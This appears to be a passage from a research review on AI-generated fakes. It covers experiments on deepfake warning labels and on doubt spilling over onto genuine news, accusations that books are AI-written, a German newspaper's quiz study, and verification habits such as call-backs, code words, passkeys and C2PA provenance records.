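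In the first experiment, 75 Americans saw a warning that the next video had "been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", then watched a fictional official, John Carter, admit to taking a bribe. Another 100 people saw no warning and watched a version in which noise from a slot machine covered the incriminating words. Everyone rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The average rating was 0.87 in the group that saw the warning and −0.40 in the other group. Of the 75 people who saw the warning, 52 agreed that the video was a deepfake. Their average rating was also 0.87, and 28 of them said Carter was guilty because of what the video showed.

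In the second experiment, with 275 people, the average rating was 2.14 for those who saw the deepfake without a warning, 0.62 for those who saw it labelled and −0.29 for those who saw the version with the words covered. The label therefore removed a little over 60 per cent of the video's effect. In the third experiment, 223 British participants saw a video in which a vegan influencer seemed to confess to eating meat. Of the 30 people who saw the labelled deepfake and agreed that it was fake, half still relied on it to conclude that she had eaten meat.

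It is less certain that these people knew the videos were fake. The researchers seem to have counted anyone who thought the video was "maybe" a deepfake as believing the warning. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a confession is genuine, and a 30 per cent chance that the man is guilty if it isn't. That viewer should put the chance of guilt at 58 per cent, so "maybe yes" is a reasonable answer to whether he is guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky also acknowledge that the man and his story were invented, and that participants may have accepted the confession as part of the plot, as people do in films.

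Labels can also be wrong. In the second experiment, about 66 per cent of people who saw a genuine video labelled as a deepfake judged Carter guilty because of the video, compared with 90 per cent of those who saw it without a label. In the third experiment, the label made no clear difference to how people judged the genuine video.

In the third experiment, 24 of the 30 people who thought a labelled deepfake was fake pointed to something in the video, such as a visual defect, and only 6 mentioned the warning. The label may work partly by prompting people to look for flaws, in which case it will help less as fakes improve. A general alert depends even more on people's ability to spot flaws, because it doesn't say which video is fake. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British experiment in which 21.6 per cent of participants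 correctly picked the one deepfake out of five videos, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, got a similar result from two larger experiments, each with 1,250 British participants. In a deepfake video, a witness accused a politician of causing a hit-and-run crash. Participants warned that the video was a deepfake and probably false blamed the politician less than those who weren't warned, but more than those who saw no video. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness had fraud convictions, but the warning and this information together only halved the video's effect.

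Spearing and colleagues suggest that people kept relying on the accusation because removing it would have left the story without a suspect. If so, a label might work better when it comes with an account of what really happened, though these experiments didn't test that.

In the study of fake political speeches that Petrova reported, American participants thought worse of the politician after seeing the deepfake twice than after seeing it once, though the second viewing didn't make the fake more believable. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week.

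### Labels at the pace of a news feed

Clark and Lewandowsky, like Spearing and colleagues, showed each participant one video, with at most one warning. Spearing's participants saw the warning on its own for at least five seconds, while a label on social media is usually easier to miss. Any claim about how people respond to their thousandth label is an inference from warnings in browsers and on phones.

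If someone scrolls past 300 posts a day and a tenth of them carry an AI label, they see 30 labels a day, about six times as many warnings as the students saw. In the study's model, the refusal rate for a fixed warning falls to 50 per cent after roughly 77 warnings, ignoring any recovery overnight. At 30 labels a day, this would take less than three days. This isn't a forecast, because a label on a post isn't a permission screen, but labels could wear off this quickly if they work the same way.

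Most labels would also mark harmless content, such as a cartoon or a tidied-up holiday photograph. "Made with AI" is then accurate, but people who take it as a warning will see mostly false alarms. Labelling only deceptive posts would avoid this, but detection software makes mistakes. If 1 post in 100 is deceptive, the same rate as in the inbox example, and a detector catches 90 per cent of these but wrongly flags 2 per cent of other posts, only 31 per cent of the posts it flags are deceptive. People would have good reason to doubt such a label, as they doubted Chrome's identity warnings.

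A small label under a post also doesn't block anything, so it is more like the browser padlock, which nobody looked at, than a full-page warning. Changing the label's design might hold people's attention longer, but it wouldn't make them trust it more. It could also make the label easier to fake, because people wouldn't know what a real one looked like.

Fraud alerts can be much rarer, and they can stop a payment until the customer responds. Suppose that 1 payment in 10,000 is fraudulent and that a bank's alerts catch 80 per cent of frauds. If the bank also flags 5 per cent of genuine payments, a customer who makes 30 payments a month sees an alert about every three weeks, and only about 1 alert in 630 is for a real fraud. If it flags 0.1 per cent of genuine payments, the customer sees an alert about once in three years, and about 1 in 14 is for a real fraud. Making alerts this much rarer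 and more believable without missing more fraud would require a large improvement in the system's ability to tell fraudulent payments from genuine ones, raising its d' from about 2.5 to 3.9.

People may also ignore warnings because they are used to ignoring other notifications. One analysis that Vance and colleagues cite found that Android users got nearly 26 notifications a day. Tuning out one kind of message can make people tune out others, but Vance and colleagues left for future research the question of whether this happens with security warnings.

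### A year of labels on a real platform

The best test would be a field trial of about a year on a social media platform. The platform would randomly assign users to see no AI labels, a fixed label on all AI-made posts, a label whose design changes, or a label only on posts that fact checkers had found deceptive. Another group would have to click through a full-screen warning before seeing those posts. Users would see labels as often as they normally would and would not be told to look out for them.

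Researchers would measure whether people believed and shared the false claims, using short surveys in the first week and then every few months. Asking only whether people had noticed a label would miss the problem that Clark and Lewandowsky found. The surveys should also include genuine posts that the platform had labelled by mistake, to measure the harm from false alarms.

Some users in each group should have a two-week break from labels halfway through the study. If labels worked better after the break, or if labels with a changing design kept working for longer, habituation would be part of the problem. If neither the break nor the changing design helped, but labels regained their effect after a period in which they were nearly always right, people would probably have learned to distrust them.

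If the fixed label reduced belief in fakes as much after a year as in the first week, the fear that AI labels wear off would be mistaken. If only the rare, blocking warning still worked, platforms would have to reserve warnings for the most harmful fakes. If people who noticed and trusted the labels still believed what the fakes showed, no new design would be enough, and this would strengthen the case for Clark and Lewandowsky's suggestion that platforms remove harmful deepfakes altogether.

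## Whether warnings about fakes make people doubt genuine content

Someone who reads that deepfakes are everywhere may become warier of true reports as well as fakes. Researchers call this loss of belief in genuine content "spillover". If it is large and lasts, some of the effort to protect people from AI deception is producing the general doubt that the third position predicts.

Several experiments have found that warnings about fakes make people doubt genuine content too. The effect is usually small, and in the one study here that checked again later, it had gone within a week. How much it matters depends largely on how rare fakes are.

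### Where people start

Most people can tell true news from false, at least when the false news is notorious. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of news items. People rated true news 1.12 standard deviations higher than false news, a large gap. They also underrated true news slightly more than they overrated false news, by 0.32 standard deviations.

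On a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), people rated false news 0.36 and true news 0.60 on average, before weighting by sample size. The difference of 0.24 measures how well they tell the two apart. A perfect judge would rate false news 0 and true news 1, so people were off by 0.36 on false news and 0.40 on true news. The extra 0.04 error on true news measures their lean towards doubt.

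Among the participants whose individual ratings were available, 59 per cent erred towards doubt and 35 per cent towards belief. People leaned strongly towards doubt (0.58) on stories that suited the other side's politics, but showed no clear lean on stories that suited their own. They also doubted headlines with a picture and an opening sentence, as on Facebook, more than headlines alone (0.56 against 0.23).

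This seems to contradict truth-default theory, which holds that people believe by default. Both could be right, since being asked whether a headline is accurate gives people a reason to be suspicious. The result also depends on how researchers choose the false stories. Nearly all of these came from fact-checking sites, which pick claims that stand out. Three American research papers with 10,170 participants took headlines from news outlets as they appeared. Their participants were worse at telling true from false and erred towards belief. The result is therefore not enough to conclude that people are too sceptical of news in general.

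### What a general warning does

*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of the spillover experiments, with 6,127 participants in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong in the autumn of 2022. Participants read two mock Facebook posts carrying one of six messages about misinformation, while a control group got none. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two invented ones on a four-point scale. The table shows the American results as differences from the control group, in points on that scale.

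| Message | Belief in false statements | Doubt about true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check that stresses who made the claim | −0.35 | +0.11 |
| Fact-check that stresses the claim itself | −0.37 | No clear change |
| Tips for spotting misinformation | −0.14 | No clear change |
| Tips for spotting biased news | No clear change | +0.10 |
| News report on the threat of misinformation | −0.14 | +0.13 |
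| Similar report, adding that misinformation is rare | −0.27 | +0.13 |

In Poland, four of the six messages increased doubt about true statements by 0.13 to 0.16 points. In Hong Kong, the effects were in the same direction, but none was clear. Most of the messages did not change trust in journalists, scientists and other institutions.

Each American group had only about 290 people, so the figures for doubt have a margin of error of about 0.1, and the differences between rows in that column mean little. It is clearer that the messages lowered belief in false statements overall, and that many also lowered belief in true ones by a smaller or similar amount. In the United States, only the two fact-checks left people clearly better at separating true from false. In Poland, the plain news report left people worse at it.

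In *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?*, van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme (2023) had 1,305 Americans read an article and then rate the credibility of four headlines, all true, from 0 to 100. People who had read a warning about the spread of misinformation gave lower ratings than a control group that had read about the restoration of a painting. So did people who had read actual misinformation. When a fact-check followed the misinformation, ratings were about the same as in the control group.

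The effect of the misinformation article is weak evidence of general doubt, because it came mainly from the half of the study about climate change. There, the article denied that humans cause warming and the headlines assumed that they do, so anyone who believed the article had a reason to doubt the headlines. The warning is better evidence, because it contradicted none of the headlines.

*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) tested warnings about generative AI on 897 Canadians in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a false story about Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. Another group watched a similar video about making art. A control group watched no video. Everyone then saw eight news items, four genuine and four made with AI, and said whether each event had happened.

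The odds that people called an item fake were 16 per cent higher after the disinformation video than without a video, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 54 per cent. The art video had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. Neither video made people better at telling genuine items from fakes, which they could barely do anyway (average d' of 0.15). After the disinformation video, most people said they felt scared and no longer knew what to believe.

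Tulin and colleagues conclude that the doubt spilled over to genuine news because they found no difference between the video's effect on genuine items and its effect on fakes. A measured drop in belief in the genuine items alone would be stronger evidence. When they calculated response bias person by person, the average moved towards answering "fake", from −0.07 in the control group to −0.22, but this difference could also be chance.

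For video, the evidence comes from the British experiment in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023). Participants watched five clips of the actor Tom Cruise, one of them a deepfake, and were told that at least one was a deepfake. About a fifth correctly picked out only the deepfake. The other 78 per cent all accused at least one genuine clip, and 45 per cent of participants named more than one clip. Those who named a single clip were right 39 per cent of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing, so they had some skill. Many of the others went wrong by suspecting too many clips.

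This experiment can't show that the warning caused the suspicion, because the researchers asked the unwarned groups a different question, which was whether anything in the clips had seemed out of the ordinary. About a third of people said yes, whether or not the set included the deepfake. People who already knew about deepfakes were about 14 percentage points more likely to say yes, but they were not clearly better at noticing when a deepfake was there. Lewis and colleagues also cite two survey experiments by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in which a general warning about deepfakes made people disbelieve both real and fake clips.

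### What the absence of a label tells people

A label on a particular post is a more precise warning than a general alert, but it can also change how much viewers trust unlabelled posts. Viewers may assume that the platform has checked everything, and so believe unlabelled posts more. Psychologists studying headlines have called this the implied truth effect. The label may instead remind viewers that fakes are circulating, and make them doubt unlabelled posts too.

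Some extra belief is reasonable. If a share p of posts are fakes and the platform labels a share L of those fakes, the chance that an unlabelled post is fake is

p(1 − L) ÷ (1 − pL)

If 10 per cent of posts are fakes and a platform labels 90 per cent of the fakes, only about 1 in 90 unlabelled posts is fake. If it labels 10 per cent of them, the figure is about 1 in 11, hardly better than the 1 in 10 with no labels. Viewers who think the platform catches nearly everything, when it catches very little, will trust unlabelled fakes too much.

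Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested which effect is stronger. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, mostly about politics. Six had genuine photographs and six had images that AI had made or altered. Two of the three groups saw labels on three of the AI images, reading "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants rated whether each event had really happened.

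Both labels lowered belief in the images that carried them by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 0.27 standard deviations). Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.019 (0.057 standard deviations), about a fifth of that drop. An older study of fact-check labels, which Pawelczyk and colleagues use for comparison, found that belief in unlabelled headlines rose about a third as much as belief in labelled ones fell.

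In this experiment, the labels made people slightly more trusting of the unlabelled images. That was mostly good, because the increase was clearest for genuine photographs (0.024). The increase for unlabelled AI images was 0.011, which could be chance. The study was too small to establish that the two increases differ.

The rise was also far smaller than the labels justified. Half of the images were AI-generated and half of those were labelled, so the chance that an unlabelled image was AI-generated fell from one in two to one in three. A viewer who knew this should have raised their belief by about 17 points, but participants raised theirs by about 2. On a real platform, even 2 points could be too much. If 10 per cent of posts are fake and the platform labels 5 per cent of those, the justified rise is less than half a point.

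General warnings do more damage than labels, probably because a label makes people suspicious of one post, while a general warning doesn't identify which posts to doubt, so people become suspicious of everything. Lewis and colleagues cite earlier research on headlines that also found specific warnings did less damage than general ones.

### Labels on accurate content

Specific labels can still make people doubt accurate content. Pawelczyk's participants responded almost identically to the labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading", which suggests that they took "AI-generated" as a sign of falsehood too. Altay and Gilardi (2024), whom Pawelczyk and colleagues cite, found that people trusted headlines less when they were labelled "AI-generated", even if the headlines were true.

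News organisations that disclose their use of AI face this problem. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people in a laboratory read short articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written from real news reports. Each article had no notice about AI, a one-line notice, or a paragraph explaining what the AI had done and saying that human editors had reviewed the text.

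The paragraph-long notice lowered readers' trust and made them less willing to subscribe, while the one-line notice did neither. Both notices made readers more likely to spend a token to see an article's source, and the longer notice had the larger effect. About two-thirds of participants still preferred the longer notice.

The study had 40 participants, so its estimates of the size of these effects are unreliable. If the effects hold up, a newspaper that explains its use of AI carefully will lose readers to one that says little or nothing. The extra source-checking is a more hopeful result, since looking up a source is more useful than disbelieving the article. But participants said they checked sources mainly because the topic interested them.

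### Genuine work called fake

People also dismiss genuine material outside experiments. In *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023) collected 4,869 tweets about deepfakes and Russia's war in Ukraine from the first seven months of 2022. Much of the misinformation they found was people calling real footage a deepfake. Some users believed that world leaders were dead and that deepfakes had replaced them, four years before the similar rumour about Netanyahu. Because the sample included only tweets about deepfakes, it can't show how many viewers doubted real footage.

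Readers now make similar accusations against books. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, examined 863 reviews of three stars or fewer for 78 Amazon bestsellers. A language model flagged 38 of them (4.4 per cent) as accusing the book of being AI-written, though two made no such accusation. Flagged reviews made up 35 per cent of the sampled reviews of books about generative AI and less than 6 per cent in every other category.

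Two of the accusations are certainly false, because they concern books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. A reviewer of the 2019 book complained that it "read like copied from ChatGPT". Dibia's counts imply that 223 of the 863 reviews concern books published before 2023, so about 1 per cent of those reviews make a false accusation. About 5 per cent of the reviews of newer books make an accusation. If readers wrongly accuse newer books as often as older ones, roughly one accusation in six is false.

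An estimate based on two reviews could easily be far off. It is also probably too low, because some reviews of the older books must date from before ChatGPT, when nobody could have made the accusation.

Some of the other accusations look well founded. Reviewers of one gardening guide said that its author didn't exist and that its photographs showed the wrong plants. But seven of the 36 accusations came with no evidence, and many others were based on dashes, repetition or shallow writing. Guides to computer security exams drew several accusations, perhaps because such books follow the exam syllabus and tend to sound alike. Some readers seem to use "AI-generated" to mean "badly written". The accused books ranked no lower on Amazon's bestseller lists than the others.

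An individual author can lose much more. According to ifeng's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* ("AI-writing accusations sweep through publishing", 2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED, Hachette cancelled the American edition of the horror novel *Shy Girl* and stopped selling it in Britain. The AI-detection company Pangram said AI had generated about 78 per cent of the text. The author, Mia Ballard, denies using AI to write it and says an editor used AI to revise an earlier, self-published version.

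Other writers have denied similar accusations. The News International's *Author of bestselling novel denies allegations he used AI for writing* (2026) reports that the Haitian-Canadian novelist Thelyson Orélien did so while admitting to past plagiarism. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* (2026) reports that Kathryn O'Connor Mertens says her drafts, handwritten notes and research show that she wrote her novel herself. Both cases remain disputed, so they don't show how often such accusations are false.

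Accusations of using AI are hard to answer because there is no accepted way to prove that a person wrote a text. Several companies sell software that records an author's typing and revisions, but Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, points out that a user could type out what a chatbot had written. The uncertainty behind the liar's dividend also leaves an honest writer unable to clear their name. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, opposes making authors prove that their work is their own.

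### Whether the doubt costs more than it saves

In most cases, the messages in the study by Hoes and colleagues did at least as much good as harm when judged item by item. The news report on misinformation lowered belief in a false statement by 0.14 points and belief in a true one by 0.13. But people see far more true items than false ones. Van der Meer and colleagues cite research estimating that false information makes up less than 1 per cent of people's news diets.

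Suppose someone reads 100 news items, one of them false, and the news report's warning affects every item as it affected the test statements. The reader becomes 0.14 points less wrong about the false item and 0.13 points more wrong about each of the 99 true ones, so the total loss in accuracy is about 90 times the gain. For the fact-check that stressed who made the claim, the loss is about 30 times the gain. False items would have to make up nearly a quarter of the reader's news before that fact-check improved accuracy overall, and nearly half before the news report did.

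These calculations treat doubting a true story as equal in harm to believing a false one. Believing the false one is often worse, as with a false report that a candidate has withdrawn. A warning can be worthwhile if the fake it concerns would do at least 90 times as much harm as an ordinary case of someone doubting a true story. Few general warnings about "misinformation" meet that standard.

The sums also depend on the doubt lasting. When Hoes and colleagues questioned their American participants again a week later, all the effects had disappeared, both the benefits and the harm. That is reassuring about a single message, but it doesn't show what happens to people who see such messages every week for years. The effects might add up, or people might start to ignore the messages, as they do security warnings, and lose the protection too.

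Tulin and colleagues suggest that years of warnings may explain why even people who saw no video leaned slightly towards answering "fake". But in their control group, that tendency was small enough to be due to chance.

### When doubt is the right response

As fakes become more common, some extra doubt is sensible. Overall, Tulin's participants judged 46 per cent of the news items genuine, close to the true figure of 50 per cent. They couldn't tell which items were which, so calling about half of them fake was reasonable.

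The same habit would be badly wrong for someone whose news is 99 per cent true. People should therefore be much more doubtful in some places than in others, and a warning that raises doubt equally everywhere is a poor way to encourage this, even as fakes multiply.

The experiments can't show whether people make this adjustment. Many use an even mix of true and false items, and some hide the items' sources. Van der Meer and colleagues removed the names of the news outlets, and Pawelczyk and colleagues blurred the account names. Someone who distrusts a headline with no source in a survey may still believe the evening news.

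### Raising trust in reliable news

Telling people how rare misinformation is has been proposed as a remedy, but so far it has worked poorly. In the American part of the study by Hoes and colleagues, adding this reassurance to a news report did not reduce doubt about true statements. In the experiment by van der Meer and colleagues, people who read a similar message believed true headlines more than people who read a warning, but no more than people who read an unrelated text about a restored painting. *Striking the balance between fake and real* compared ordinary warnings with warnings that put the threat in proportion, using 1,105 Americans. Neither kind improved people's overall ability to tell true from false.

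Fact-checks of specific claims reduced belief in false statements more than anything else in the table, and they caused no measurable spillover in the experiment by van der Meer and colleagues. But they only work after a false claim has appeared, and fact-checkers can't cover everything. Platforms could also label genuine content. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe an experiment in which adding "Verified" labels to true headlines removed the extra belief that warning labels had given to unlabelled headlines.

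Some researchers want to raise trust in reliable news by telling readers that most of it is accurate. A simple calculation supports this approach. On Pfänder and Altay's scale, false news had an average rating of 0.36. If 1 item in 100 is false, eliminating all belief in it would improve a reader's total accuracy across the 100 items by 0.36. Raising the average rating of true news from 0.600 to 0.604 would help about as much.

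But a message that made people believe everything a little more would also pass that test, and it would be dangerous if readers carried the same trust over to phone calls and invoices. Messages about trust therefore need the same check as warnings, which is whether people get better at telling genuine items from fakes.

Advice about particular situations, such as calling back anyone who asks for money, might make people doubt genuine content less, because it tells them what to do without suggesting that the news or their relatives are probably fake. None of these experiments tested such advice, so this is only a guess.

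### Testing warnings on an ordinary mix of news

A better experiment would repeat the warnings for several months and vary how common fakes are. Researchers would randomly assign people to receive no messages, weekly general warnings about AI fakes, fact-checks of specific claims, or advice on what to do about requests for money. Within each group, each person would see a news feed in which 1%, 10% or 50% of the items were fake.

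Asking people whether each item is real would make them suspicious. The researchers could instead ask factual questions a few days later, such as whether a minister had resigned, and record which stories people opened and shared. They should measure belief in true and false items separately, and test everyone again a few months after the messages stop. To detect effects as small as those Hoes and colleagues found, they would need about 500 people for each combination of message and feed, plus extra to allow for dropouts.

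If belief in true stories fell further with each month of warnings, even among people whose feed had few fakes, that would strongly support the third position. If the effects on true and false stories both faded after the first weeks, the warnings would be doing little harm or good. The hopeful position would get its strongest support if people who saw few fakes went back to trusting what they read, while people who saw many stayed wary. Both groups would have learned how much doubt their own feed deserves, even if they never learned to spot a fake by eye.

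## Whether trust can move from content to sources and checks

Someone who can't spot a fake by looking or listening can still rely on a source that vouches for it, such as a newspaper that checks its pictures, or on a procedure, such as calling the person back. This adaptation could still work even if fakes get much better. But people have to start relying on sources and procedures instead of their own eyes and ears, and those sources and procedures have to deserve their trust.

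### A quiz that readers failed

*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that worry about fakes sends people towards trusted sources. It reports what happened when the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected Munich daily, showed its readers how hard AI images are to recognise.

In late February and early March 2025, the newspaper invited subscribers by email, and 1 per cent of visitors to its website by pop-up, to take a quiz. Of the 17,199 people who took it, 16,195 were subscribers. A random half looked for the AI images in three pairs of pictures, choosing from "left", "right", "both" or "none". The other half saw only real photographs and tried to name the countries they came from. The group looking for AI images got 28 per cent of the answers right, barely more than the 25 per cent expected from random guessing.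 The group naming countries got 88 per cent right.

The AI quiz raised readers' concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations and lowered their trust in news, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, by 0.1. But it also increased their daily visits to the newspaper's website by 2.5 per cent just afterwards, and five months later they were 1.1 percentage points more likely to still be subscribers.

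Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) presented fuller results under the same title, which show that these changes were small. On a scale that runs up to 3, trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell by 0.02 points from an average of 2.9. The later version gives the overall fall in trust as 0.05 standard deviations, which is close to the average of the separate falls for the six outlets and platforms, while the figure of 0.1 fits an index that combines them. The extra visits in the first three days came to about one for every three readers. Visits rose by 1.8 per cent over the first five days but by only 0.7 per cent in the third week, and the third-week rise could be due to chance. Readers didn't say they would pay more.

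The effect on subscriptions matters more to a newspaper, and it lasted longer. About 2.9 per cent of the subscribers who took the AI quiz cancelled within five months, compared with about 4.1 per cent of those who took the country quiz. The difference is fewer than 40 people among the 6,158 subscribers the researchers followed, and the plausible range for the gain in retention is 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. That is still a large effect for a quiz that took about four minutes, and the researchers value it at €456,000 a year.

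### How a newspaper can lose trust and gain readers

In beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*, Campante explained the idea behind the experiment, that if trustworthiness "becomes really scarce, then it becomes very valuable". The researchers' model treats each news outlet as a noisy signal of what is happening, and readers use an outlet less if its reports contain more error. AI exposes every outlet to the same amount of added error, Δ, but a trustworthy outlet lets through only a fraction α of it. Trust in that outlet falls because its reports become less accurate, but readers may use it more because its accuracy relative to other outlets rises.

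A simplified example shows when that happens. Suppose a reader relies on a newspaper with an error of 1 and a social media feed with an error of 2, weighting each in inverse proportion to its error. The newspaper then gets two-thirds of the weight. Now suppose AI adds an error of 2 to the feed, raising it to 4. If the newspaper lets through only a quarter of the new error, its own error rises to 1.5 and its share of the weight rises to 73 per cent. If it lets all of it through, its error rises to 3 and its share falls to 57 per cent.

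The newspaper in this example started with half the feed's error, so it gains only if it keeps out more than half of the new error. If it had started with a tenth, it would have to keep out more than 90 per cent. An outlet with an excellent reputation therefore can't simply wait for its rivals to get worse.

Keeping fakes out also costs money. In an extension of the model, outlets choose how much to spend on it, and the better ones spend more and can charge more. But checking is getting more expensive, and *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes why, drawing on interviews by *Columbia Journalism Review*. Investigators who once needed little more than a laptop and a phone may now need expensive software, and independent footage from Iran and Gaza is scarcer than it was from Syria and Ukraine. Careful newsrooms also make mistakes. After an explosion at a Gaza hospital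 complex in October 2023, several reached conflicting conclusions from the same bystander video.

### People without a newspaper they trust

Nearly everyone in the experiment already paid for the newspaper and gave it almost the highest possible score for trust. The most and least frequent readers became equally concerned about misinformation. Heavy readers, who averaged 11 visits a day, made about 2 per cent more visits, but light readers, who visited about once every three days, did not change how often they visited.

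The figures for light readers are too uncertain to show that only committed readers respond. They are consistent with anything from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about a fifth, so a gain of 2.5 per cent could easily have gone undetected. The experiment provides no evidence about people who never visit the site.

The change in attitudes may not last either. A survey in February 2026 found no effect of the quiz on concern or trust. But it sampled 1,683 different people, so it doesn't directly show that the original readers stopped worrying.

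Campante and colleagues registered a larger trial, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), that September. They planned for about 100,000 subscribers, later raised to 150,000, in three equal groups. One group got an email with an article and quiz on how to recognise deepfake videos, another got one about an ordinary news story, and the third got no email. The second group is there to test whether any reminder of the newspaper brings people back. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results, and the researchers' presentation in July 2026 didn't include any. Even a clear result would again apply only to subscribers of one newspaper.

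Outside that group, people don't seem to be moving towards trusted publishers. The yearly survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford, found that 37 per cent of people in 48 markets trust the news, the lowest share since it began asking in 2015, according to iMEdD Lab (2026). Trust fell by at least five points in 19 of the markets. Platforms have also overtaken publishers as the leading sources of news globally, according to the Reuters Institute (2026). Many things other than AI could have caused these shifts, and easily made fakes may even have slowed the move to platforms. But if a shortage of trustworthy news were already the main force in the market, publishers should be gaining audience share.

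More hopefully, the survey's lead author, Jim Egan, said in a University of Oxford statement (2026) that people largely continue to trust the news providers they know best. This fits the German result and suggests that AI fakes may push people further towards the sources they already use. That wouldn't be an improvement for someone whose most familiar source is a careless video channel.

Many people don't have a source they trust strongly. *Maybe America's trust problem isn't as dire as it looks* (Radcliffe and Burton, 2026) describes a summer 2026 poll that asked American adults about many sources of information, including newspapers, governments and social media. Public broadcasters ranked highest, but only 27 per cent of adults trusted them "a great deal" or "quite a bit".

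### What people say about trust and what they do

In a poll of Russian internet users by the state pollster VCIOM, reported in ВЦИОМ's *Девятый вал дипфейков* ("The Ninth Wave of Deepfakes", 2026), 88 per cent had some idea of what a deepfake is, 55 per cent had come across one, and another 18 per cent thought they might have. According to АПН's *46% россиян перестали верить видеоконтенту в интернете* ("46 per cent of Russians have stopped believing online video", 2026), 46 per cent no longer believed what they saw online, but only 28 per cent were prepared to use social networks and messaging apps less.

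These figures are compatible. People use messaging apps to talk to their families and may watch videos without caring whether they are real. The 28 per cent is also only a stated intention, and the poll doesn't measure behaviour. Hardly anyone who says they believe nothing online can mean it literally, since they presumably still look up the weather there.

The same poll suggests that distrust hasn't made people less confident in their own judgment. The share who thought they could recognise a deepfake rose by 15 points in a year to 63 per cent, and was above 80 per cent among younger adults. In experiments, people usually identify deepfakes only a little better than they would by guessing. Someone who distrusts online video in general but trusts their own ability to spot fakes has little reason to look for a source or a check.

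AP-NORC (2026), which ran the poll that Radcliffe and Burton describe, found that 37 per cent of American adults think it is easy to know whether information is true, about the same as in 2024. AI generators improved greatly in those two years. People may not have noticed the improvement, or they may already have found it hard to tell what is true.

How often people check is a better guide than what they tell pollsters about trust. The Decoder reports Reuters Institute figures on people who get news from AI chatbots. Of those who click through to a source, 44 per cent do so to verify facts and 43 per cent to check where the information came from. Checking is a more common reason for clicking among them than among people who come from search engines or social media. But chatbot users have less reason to click because they already have an answer.

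### Calling back and agreeing a word

Checking procedures are better suited to fraud than to news, because the target of a fraud usually has to do something, such as pay, and can check first.

In a call-back, the person who receives a request hangs up and calls a number that must come from a record older than the request, such as a staff directory or the back of a bank card. Even a criminal who completely controls the incoming call usually can't control the outgoing one.

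Phoning the supposed sender to check a message fails if the number comes from that message, if the criminal has already altered the directory, or if the criminal has persuaded a phone company to move that person's number to another SIM card. The most common failure is probably that nobody makes the call. In the $129 million American case, the fake lawyer gave a reason not to consult anyone else.

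Calling back on a known number confirms only who is making a request. It doesn't help against a new friend who recommends a fake investment, because that friend never claimed to be someone the victim already knew. The victim has no earlier number to call, and the friend will answer the new one and confirm everything.

A family code word helps when the caller in a "distress" scam claims that the relative's own phone is lost or broken, so nobody can ring it to check. The family agrees on the word in person, keeps it out of messages and social media, and asks for it when a relative calls in trouble. A caller who doesn't know the word could still be a frightened grandchild who forgot it, so the sensible next step is to ring another family member. The word becomes useless once anyone has said it to an impostor, and a panicked grandparent may not think to ask for it.

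In December 2024 the FBI advised families to choose a secret word to verify each other's identity. Nobody appears to have published a trial of whether people remember to use one under pressure, or reliable figures on how many families have one. Figures on how many firms require call-backs, and how often staff skip them, are just as hard to find. The case for both habits therefore rests on sound but limited reasoning about how the scams work, not on measured results.

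### Checks that run without anyone's judgement

Phishing-resistant sign-in checks a website's address automatically, so the user doesn't have to spot a fake. When someone registers with a site, their phone, computer or security key creates a pair of linked codes, keeps one secret and gives the other to the site. At each sign-in, the site sends a random number, and the device signs it with the secret code for that exact web address. A convincing copy of the site has a different address, so the device has no code for it. Passwords and texted codes lack this protection because people can type them into a fake page.

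Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring security keys in early 2017. The claim is Google's own, but the effect is far larger than any phishing course has produced. Many large services now offer this kind of sign-in to the public as "passkeys".

Criminals can still get around it. Many sites keep a password as a fallback, and a caller with a cloned voice may persuade a help desk to reset an employee's account.

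In Britain, a banking service called Confirmation of Payee compares the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account and warns of a mismatch. Since late 2024, the law has also let a bank hold a payment for up to four business days if it has good reason to suspect fraud. The delay gives the customer time to calm down or talk to somebody, and the bank time to ask questions.

Both checks can fail if the criminal coaches the victim. A caller posing as the bank's fraud department can claim that the name won't match because the account is a secret "safe" account, and tell the victim what to say if the bank rings. Holding payments also delays honest customers, some of whom are buying a house or paying wages.

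### Signed records and credits

Provenance systems try to let viewers check where a picture came from and how it was edited. A camera or editing program records how it made or changed a file, calculates a short digital fingerprint of the contents and signs both. The next program that follows the standard adds its own signed entry. A viewer's software can then check whether the signatures are valid and whether the fingerprint still matches the file, which it won't if someone has altered the file without recording the change. The main standard is C2PA, and its records are often called "Content Credentials".

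A valid record proves where a file came from, but not that its content is true. For example, a person could use a signing camera to photograph a fake image on a screen, and the record would still be accurate.

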